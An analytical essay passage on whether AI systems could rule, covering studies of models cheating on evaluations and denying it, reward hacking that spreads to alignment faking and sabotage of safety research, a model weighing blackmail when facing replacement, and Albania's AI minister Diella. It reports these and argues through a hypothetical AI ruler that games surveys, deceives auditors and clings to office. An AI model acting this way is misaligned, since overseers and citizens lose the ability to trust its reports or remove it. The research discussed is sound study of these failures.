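*Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports some cheating in all of the institute's tests of what models can do. CyberScoop, a security news site, adds that more capable models were no more likely to cheat than less capable ones, and that the researchers blamed training techniques. Dahl insisted that competence and good faith are separate claims about human guardians. They seem to be separate in machines too, which counts against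 the hope that competence brings good faith with it.

The models also did not admit to cheating, and when a user challenged them, they said in less than half of cases that it was wrong. Citizens could not rely on such a ruler to tell them whether it had followed the rules. The officials in Djilas's account would also have denied any wrongdoing, but they at least believed that they were abolishing classes.

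Cheating on a programming test does little harm, but learning to cheat can make a model misbehave in other situations. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic let a model learn to cheat on real coding tasks. Without being trained to, it then began to fake good behaviour, cooperate with malicious users and sabotage code for safety research. InternetUA reports that Anthropic research from August 2026 also found that models which learned to cheat in training went on to more serious misconduct.

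MacDiarmid and colleagues found that when the training instructions said cheating was acceptable, the model still learned to cheat, but its wider misconduct largely disappeared. One plausible explanation is that a model that breaks rules for a reward learns to see itself as a rule-breaker, while a model with permission to cheat learns only how to cheat. If so, developers need to know how a model interpreted its training as well as what it did during training.

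An AI ruler trained in simulated cities could go wrong in the same way. Its developers might discover that it had learned to reschedule surveys, and fix that loophole without noticing that it had also become more willing to deceive auditors. Hendrycks's argument about selection suggests that commercial competition could make this worse if governments chose between AI administrators by their satisfaction figures.

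### Training that carries over to new situations

Good behavior can also spread from one situation to another. Kutasov and colleagues got their best results from training on conversations in which an AI advised people about their dilemmas. Each person could achieve a reasonable goal by breaking a norm or evading oversight, and the AI explained what it thought the person should do. The AI faced no temptation of its own in these conversations, yet training on them cut Claude Sonnet 4's rate of misconduct to about 1 percent in tests where it did.

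The conversations amounted to about 3 million tokens (words or parts of words), while direct examples of an AI resisting temptation needed about 85 million to achieve the same result. The advice also improved the model's performance on a broader audit of its behaviour, which matters more than its scores on a few familiar tests.

The quality of the advice mattered a great deal. An AI drafted the answers, then rewrote each one to fit the relevant part of Claude's constitution, Anthropic's written account of how Claude should think and behave. Without the rewriting, the misconduct rate after training was still 19 percent, not much lower than before.

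Kutasov and colleagues used roughly 12,000 stories in training. Many were about ordinary difficult conversations, and some showed an AI setting boundaries or coping with self-criticism. In a separate experiment, the benefits of training on documents about the constitution lasted through later reinforcement learning. This matters because a good character would be of little use if it disappeared when developers began rewarding results.

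After the advice training, a model that faced replacement considered blackmail and rejected it. It noted that the company's new leaders had different priorities from the old ones and wrote, "That's their right." An AI ruler that reasoned like this would leave office when citizens lawfully dismissed it, even if it thought they were making a mistake. Respect for the citizens' right to choose would give it a reason to step down that benevolence alone does not.

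Kutasov and colleagues do not believe that these methods would stop a model from learning to cheat if its training rewarded cheating. They worked mainly with Anthropic's small and medium-sized models, and do not fully understand why some of the methods work. They also found that models answered differently when asked what Claude believes and when asked what they themselves believe, so a model can evidently know how a good official would think without fully thinking that way itself.

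Jack Lindsey, of Anthropic's interpretability team, is more pessimistic in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026). He writes that alignment training, which aims to give models good goals and conduct, "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. His judgment deserves considerable weight because he works for the same company and wrote seven months later.

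The two accounts are consistent. Kutasov and colleagues also found that the obvious kind of training generalised poorly, which is partly why their success with ethical advice was surprising. Some training generalises well but much does not, and researchers cannot yet reliably predict which will. Developers can correct an AI assistant's failure after users discover it. But a supreme ruler would be in a situation that no training could fully reproduce, because developers can always switch the model off during training.

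Even very successful training would leave the problem of the power held by an AI's makers, which already worried Sætra. The better a constitution shapes a model's character, the more the constitution's writers decide how the model would govern, so citizens might want to write it themselves.

The other difficulty is that Claude also learned to defer to humans. The instructions for writing the most effective version of the direct examples called for the AI to object loudly to unjust rules while "ultimately defaulting to humans to make the final decision". That principle is excellent for an adviser and reasonable for an AI whose veto an elected assembly can override, but it gives little guidance to a supreme ruler, who makes the final decisions. If developers removed the deference so that the AI could rule, they could not assume that the rest of its good behaviour would stay the same.

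### Harm that benefits nobody

The class-interest objection, as its defenders state it, is that competent rulers share interests and rule for those interests. That does not describe a ruler that wants only high satisfaction figures. In every explanation of why the council of nine experts chose the sales tax, the choice protected the members' incomes, their office or the high earners they understood best. A ruler that raises its figures by moving a survey to hours when unhappy people are at work has a mistaken goal, but it protects nobody's interests.

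This kind of fault is harder to detect than corruption, which journalists and auditors often uncover by finding out who gained from a decision. If they investigated the survey this way, they would find no secret payments or favoured friends, and might conclude that the new hours were an innocent error. Making the government more representative would not help either. In a random sample of citizens, selfish votes can cancel out, but ten AI rulers that had all learned to raise the figures would agree with one another.

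A ruler that cares about survey results needs only people's answers, so it could have even less reason to look after people than the cathedral builder, which needed their taxes.

In one respect, though, a goal that serves nobody is less dangerous than a class interest. Soviet officials defended the system that gave them their houses and cars, but nobody would at first have such a reason to defend a misleading survey, so citizens who discovered the fault early could probably agree to correct it. This advantage might not last, because the companies that ran the surveys and the officials who supervised them would come to depend on the ruler's mistake and have their own interest in preserving it.

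The class-interest objection is directed at the good-faith premise. That premise is false if the ruler has learned the wrong goal, just as it is if the ruler is greedy. Competence makes the problem worse in either case, since a more competent ruler will find better ways to leave unhappy people out of the survey.

Such a ruler would also have a reason to stay in office, because a successor might bring back the honest survey. This interest in staying in office conflicts with the public's interest, even though the goal behind it benefits nobody, so the class-interest objection applies here. The ruler might weaken the courts or postpone elections to protect its figures, much as a human ruling class would to protect its property.

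## AI systems in public office and what the public believes about them

In September 2025, Albania's government gave an AI system called Diella the title of minister. Prime Minister Edi Rama put the system, which appears as a woman in traditional Albanian dress, in charge of overseeing public procurement. Charter 97's *In Albania, The Creators Of The First Anti-corruption AI Minister* (2026) quotes a speech in which the avatar claimed to have "no personal ambitions or interests". The government was using the argument that an engineered ruler has no interests of its own to recommend a system it had already appointed.

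Koha's *Albania created “Diella” to fight corruption* quotes Rama calling Albania "a country of cousins", where it is hard to be completely fair. Diella, as an AI, has no relatives to favour. Sultans who bought boys abroad to serve as soldiers and officials wanted the same advantage, since the boys had no local relatives.

### What Diella has done so far

Diella began as a chatbot on the Albanian government's website in January 2025. When Prime Minister Rama promoted it that September, he argued that it could make Albania "a country where public tenders are 100% free of corruption" (Euronews, 2025). *Albania Turns to Artificial Intelligence Amid Deep Corruption Crisis* (Tirana Times, 2025) adds that he expected it to be immune to bribes, intimidation and favouritism. The presidential decree that appointed Rama as prime minister also made him directly responsible for Diella, so a human politician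 is accountable for what it does.

Diella's work has been more modest than its title. Lara Jakes of the *New York Times* reported in January 2026 that Diella helps people apply for government services online. In *Diella's creators accused of corruption, Rama refuses to talk about Balluku's arrest*, Jakes says this replaced an old system of bribes for documents and appointments. The benefit comes from removing the clerk, who could delay a document and charge for speed, but an ordinary online form would also do this.

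Altax's *Is Albania really "first in the region" in public procurement?* (2025) reports that Diella helped draft terms of reference and verify documents for procurement. Diella was not yet judging bids. At a press conference in 2026, Rama said that experts had written 450 pages of technical specifications for an AI procurement system, that the World Bank had raised no objection, and that the government was ready to build it. Diella had therefore been a minister for months before anyone began to build the system that is supposed to do most of its job. IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (August 2026) reported that the government had not yet fully explained how Diella would oversee tenders.

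According to the Albanian Government transcript of the press conference, Diella will collect data about companies from more than 40 public registries, so that businesses need not gather paperwork and officials cannot tamper with it. It will also help draft the specifications, calculate the maximum price, and review and evaluate the offers. Anyone with a complaint will be able to check the whole process by hand from the beginning.

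But in another speech, which the Albanian Government also published, Rama said that "the competent commission" would make the final decision on who wins a contract, using the information Diella provides. On that description, Diella will be an adviser, with less formal power than the council of experts in Brennan's model, which could veto laws. Some accounts differ, and *Accession by Algorithm* (Verfassungsblog, 2026) describes Diella as deciding who receives public contracts. Diella could have more influence in practice than its formal role suggests, since a busy commission may well approve whatever ranking it is given.

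### A purpose that newspapers reported as a result

Jakes's article states that experts from the German Council on Foreign Relations found in December 2025 that Diella, the AI minister, had made procurement decisions more efficient and more impartial. Koha and Charter 97 repeat the claim. It is hard to reconcile with the August report, because Diella could hardly have made the judging of tenders more impartial if its role in that judging was still undecided.

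In *Albania's EU Accession Sprint*, a joint paper by researchers from four European think tanks, including the German Council, Zweers, Bechev and colleagues (2025) write that Albania was the first country to appoint an AI minister. They give the minister's purpose as "to enhance the efficiency and impartiality" of procurement decisions, but do not report that the appointment has achieved this. The paper also describes Albania's compliance with EU standards as uneven and lists procurement among the reforms still pending.

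Rama has better figures, but they date from before Diella was built, so it cannot have produced them. He told the press conference that 23.5 percent of Albanian contracts attracted only one bidder, against an EU average of 32.3 percent, and that the average procedure had 3.7 bidders, against 3.2 in the EU. These numbers may reflect real progress from other changes, such as moving tenders out of the ministries and into a central purchasing body.

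Bidder counts are also easier to inflate than they look. If three of the four bidders on a tender have agreed to lose, the tender looks competitive, but the state does no better than if it had negotiated with the fourth alone. An AI that learned to raise the number of bidders might favor such arrangements, just as an AI trained on satisfaction surveys might move the survey to hours that produce better scores.

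Jakes writes that nobody can measure how much Diella has reduced corruption, because its makers designed it to prevent corruption, not to detect it. This seems too pessimistic. If the government introduced the new system in some agencies before others, researchers could use the staggered timing, as Martínez did in Colombia, to compare the prices each group paid. But the researchers would have to be independent, and Altax noted in December 2025 that no independent audit was complete.

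Even an AI minister for procurement that judged tenders perfectly would have no say over deals that never go to tender, which might include the most valuable ones. Zweers and colleagues say that Albania bypassed its procurement procedures when it granted special investor status to the company of Jared Kushner, President Trump's son-in-law, for a luxury resort on the island of Sazan. They think the government wanted to improve relations with Trump.

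### The investigation of Diella's makers

Albania's National Agency for the Information Society (AKSHI), which is under the prime minister's authority, developed Diella and runs the state's digital infrastructure. In December 2025, the country's special anti-corruption prosecutors, SPAK, announced that AKSHI's director and deputy director were under house arrest.

The prosecutors accuse senior AKSHI officials of rigging tenders in favour of a criminal group. According to a SPAK statement reported by Tirana Times, suspects used intimidation and violence to make competitors withdraw their appeals, and some businessmen helped by issuing false invoices and taking part in tenders for show. IntelliNews, drawing on an investigation by the Organized Crime and Corruption Reporting Project, reports that officials allegedly received kickbacks, including cash hidden in wine boxes. A court or prosecutor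 has ordered the seizure of more than €40 million in assets linked to the alleged scheme.

These are allegations. The director, her deputy and two owners of technology companies face charges, but as of August 2026 prosecutors had not indicted any of them. Diella's development was not among the tenders that the scheme allegedly affected.

The investigation has continued since then. Gazeta Shqip's *Ish-drejtuesja e AKSHI-t, Mirlinda Karçanaj del pas 3 orësh nga SPAK!* reports that the former director spent more than three hours at the prosecutors' office on October 12, 2026, and must report there twice a month. By then the authorities had also arrested a businessman in the case. The same newspaper's *Ish-drejtoresha e AKSHI-t, Mirlinda Karçanaj paraqitet në SPAK* says prosecutors suspect that the criteria of several large tenders were shaped to favour particular companies.

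That last suspicion is especially relevant to Diella, because an impartial judge can be very useful to someone who controls the criteria. Suppose an AI scores two bids for a software contract. One firm bids €1 million and has little experience, so it gets a quarter of the experience points. The other bids €1.3 million and gets all the experience points. Each firm's price points are proportional to the lowest bid divided by its own bid.

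| Rule | Cheaper firm | Dearer firm |
|---|---|---|
| 90 points for price, 10 for experience | 92.5 | 79.2 |
| 60 points for price, 40 for experience | 70.0 | 86.2 |

The AI makes no mistakes and takes no bribe in either case, but whoever writes the rule can choose the winner. There may be good reasons to prefer experience, so a rule that favors it need not look suspicious. Rama's plan would also have Diella help draft the specifications, which could make such rigging harder. But someone would still have to tell Diella what the state wants to buy and how much each quality matters.

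Intimidation is even harder for software to prevent. If a gang frightens a company into withdrawing its appeal, there is no complaint to trigger a manual review, and the official record shows a tender that nobody disputed.

It would be unfair to call Diella a fraud on this evidence. Andi Hoxhaj, an expert on the Western Balkans at King's College London, told Jakes that there was "a lot of smoke", but that the government had not interfered in the investigation. He took the exposure of the case as a sign that the authorities accept that corruption is a problem. Human prosecutors, who have independent powers and can arrest people, exposed the case.

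### Whose minister

The prime minister's office and executive agencies such as AKSHI supervise Diella, and no parliamentary committee is responsible for it, according to Verfassungsblog, a forum for constitutional lawyers. This gives the opposition some reason to see it as a tool of the ruling party. Rama strengthened that impression in October 2025 when he announced that Diella was "pregnant" with 83 digital assistants, one for each member of parliament from his own Socialist Party. They would record debates for members who missed them and suggest whom to attack in reply. Such assistants have no political ambitions of their own, but their job is to advance those of the Socialists.

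Brojka's *AI in Public Procurement in Albania* (2026) finds that the 2024 amendments to the procurement law allow the use of AI without clearly assigning accountability for it. She warns that, without trained staff, unbiased data and continuous human oversight, AI could reproduce existing patterns of corruption. Verfassungsblog proposes a public register of government AI systems, independent audits and a law requiring the government to explain which values a system like Diella follows and who chose them. These proposals are sensible and would do more to justify trust in Diella than its own assurances.

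The actress Anila Bisha sued the government in 2026, alleging that it had used her face and voice for the AI minister's avatar without permission. The government denies misusing her likeness.

Diella's lack of personal interests did not determine whose interests it would be used to serve, because other people control its instructions, its data and the decisions that follow from its work. The case is not evidence of how an AI would behave if it ruled on its own judgment, because Diella has never had the power to award a contract or refuse an order from the prime minister.

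### An adviser in Abu Dhabi and a board member in Astana

Other governments have given AI official positions with clearer limits. In June 2025, the prime minister of the United Arab Emirates, Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum, announced that a "National Artificial Intelligence System" would become an advisory member of the cabinet in January 2026 and would also advise the boards of federal bodies and state companies. An adviser has no vote, so ministers can ignore its advice, though this may be harder if the advice becomes public. Ministers may also find it easier to approve a policy they already wanted if they can cite the system's support.

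In October 2025, Kazakhstan's sovereign wealth fund, Samruk-Kazyna, gave an AI system called SKAI a vote on its board of directors. The fund owns much of the country's energy and transport industry. SKAI cannot collect dividends or give jobs to relatives. But the fund supplies the system and the documents it learns from, so SKAI's vote could easily reflect the views of the people who run the fund. Unlike SKAI, a human director who disagreed with them could resign and publicly explain why.

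People outside government have also put chatbots forward for office. Lechterman mentions Alisa, a challenger to Vladimir Putin for the Russian presidency in 2018, and SAM, which developers in New Zealand built with similar ambitions. Neither won office. He is sceptical of such candidates because an elected official also has to negotiate compromises, manage staff, serve on committees and meet people with problems. Most of this difficulty did not arise for Diella, which was made a minister without being given most of a minister's duties.

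Each of these systems works inside an institution controlled by people who can switch it off, so none of them resembles Plato's guardians. They are closer to the AI that Sætra defends, which works out how to reach goals that someone else has set, although citizens in these three countries did not set the goals through the kind of democratic process he wants.

### What people say they want

In 2021, researchers at IE University in Spain asked people in several countries about cutting the number of members of their national parliament and giving those seats to an AI. Lechterman reports that 51 percent of Europeans supported the idea. Support was 40 percent in the United States, 31 percent in Britain and above 75 percent in China.

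Lechterman takes these results to suggest a very strong attraction to upgrading politics with AI, but they may show something weaker. The question combined two changes, fewer politicians and more AI, so a respondent who mainly wanted fewer politicians had a reason to say yes. It also concerned only some of the seats in a parliament, where human members could outvote the AI. A person could favour that and still be horrified by an AI with supreme power. The survey took place more than a year before the release of ChatGPT, when few respondents had ever had a long conversation with an AI, so it is a poor guide to what they would say now.

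Distrust of politicians does not neatly explain the support in these figures. British people regularly rank politicians among the least trustworthy professions, yet Britain was the least enthusiastic of the countries Lechterman mentions. China was the most enthusiastic, although people there tend to report high trust in their government. Comparisons between countries are weak evidence, since people in China may answer questions about politicians cautiously and have had different experiences of technology. Distrust could still increase support within each country. Researchers could test this by showing a random half of their respondents a story about a corrupt minister and measuring whether it raises support for AI.

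In a 2020 experiment, reported in *Artificial intelligence for political decision-making in the European Union*, Christopher Starke and Marco Lünich asked 572 people to judge decisions made by EU institutions, by AI alone, or by both together. Participants saw the existing institutions as the most open to citizens' participation, but they rated the process and its results about as highly when AI and elected institutions decided together as when the institutions decided alone. They tended to see decisions by AI alone as illegitimate.

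This is compatible with the 51 percent figure, because an AI with some of the seats in parliament would share power with elected humans. It also suggests that the public is more comfortable with the role Rama has described for Diella, in which the machine prepares the decision and a human commission makes it, than with Lechterman's algocrat. However, the participants were judging short descriptions and had not lived under any of these arrangements.

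Surveys and experiments like these measure whether people believe a machine would be impartial and whether they would accept its decisions, but they cannot establish that it would be impartial. GPT-4o ranked lives in some countries above lives in others when researchers forced it to choose, and it would have done so even if every citizen of Europe had believed in 2024 that it was neutral between nations. People can also mistakenly reject a machine that would have treated them more fairly than the official they prefer.

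What people believe about a machine's motives affects how they respond when it harms them. In *Algorithmic discrimination causes less moral outrage than human discrimination*, the psychologist Yochanan Bigman and his colleagues described cases of sex discrimination in hiring to participants. People were less outraged when an algorithm had discriminated than when a human had, largely because they thought the algorithm was less likely to have a prejudiced motive. They were also less inclined to hold the company legally liable. They were probably right about the motive, but that did not help the women who did not get the jobs.

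A government could benefit from the same reaction. If citizens believe an AI minister cannot be corrupt, they have less reason to check its decisions, and the people who control it may escape some of the anger they would otherwise face. When Rama announced Diella's appointment, one Albanian quoted by Tirana Times predicted on Facebook that "the stealing will continue, but now the blame will go to Diella."
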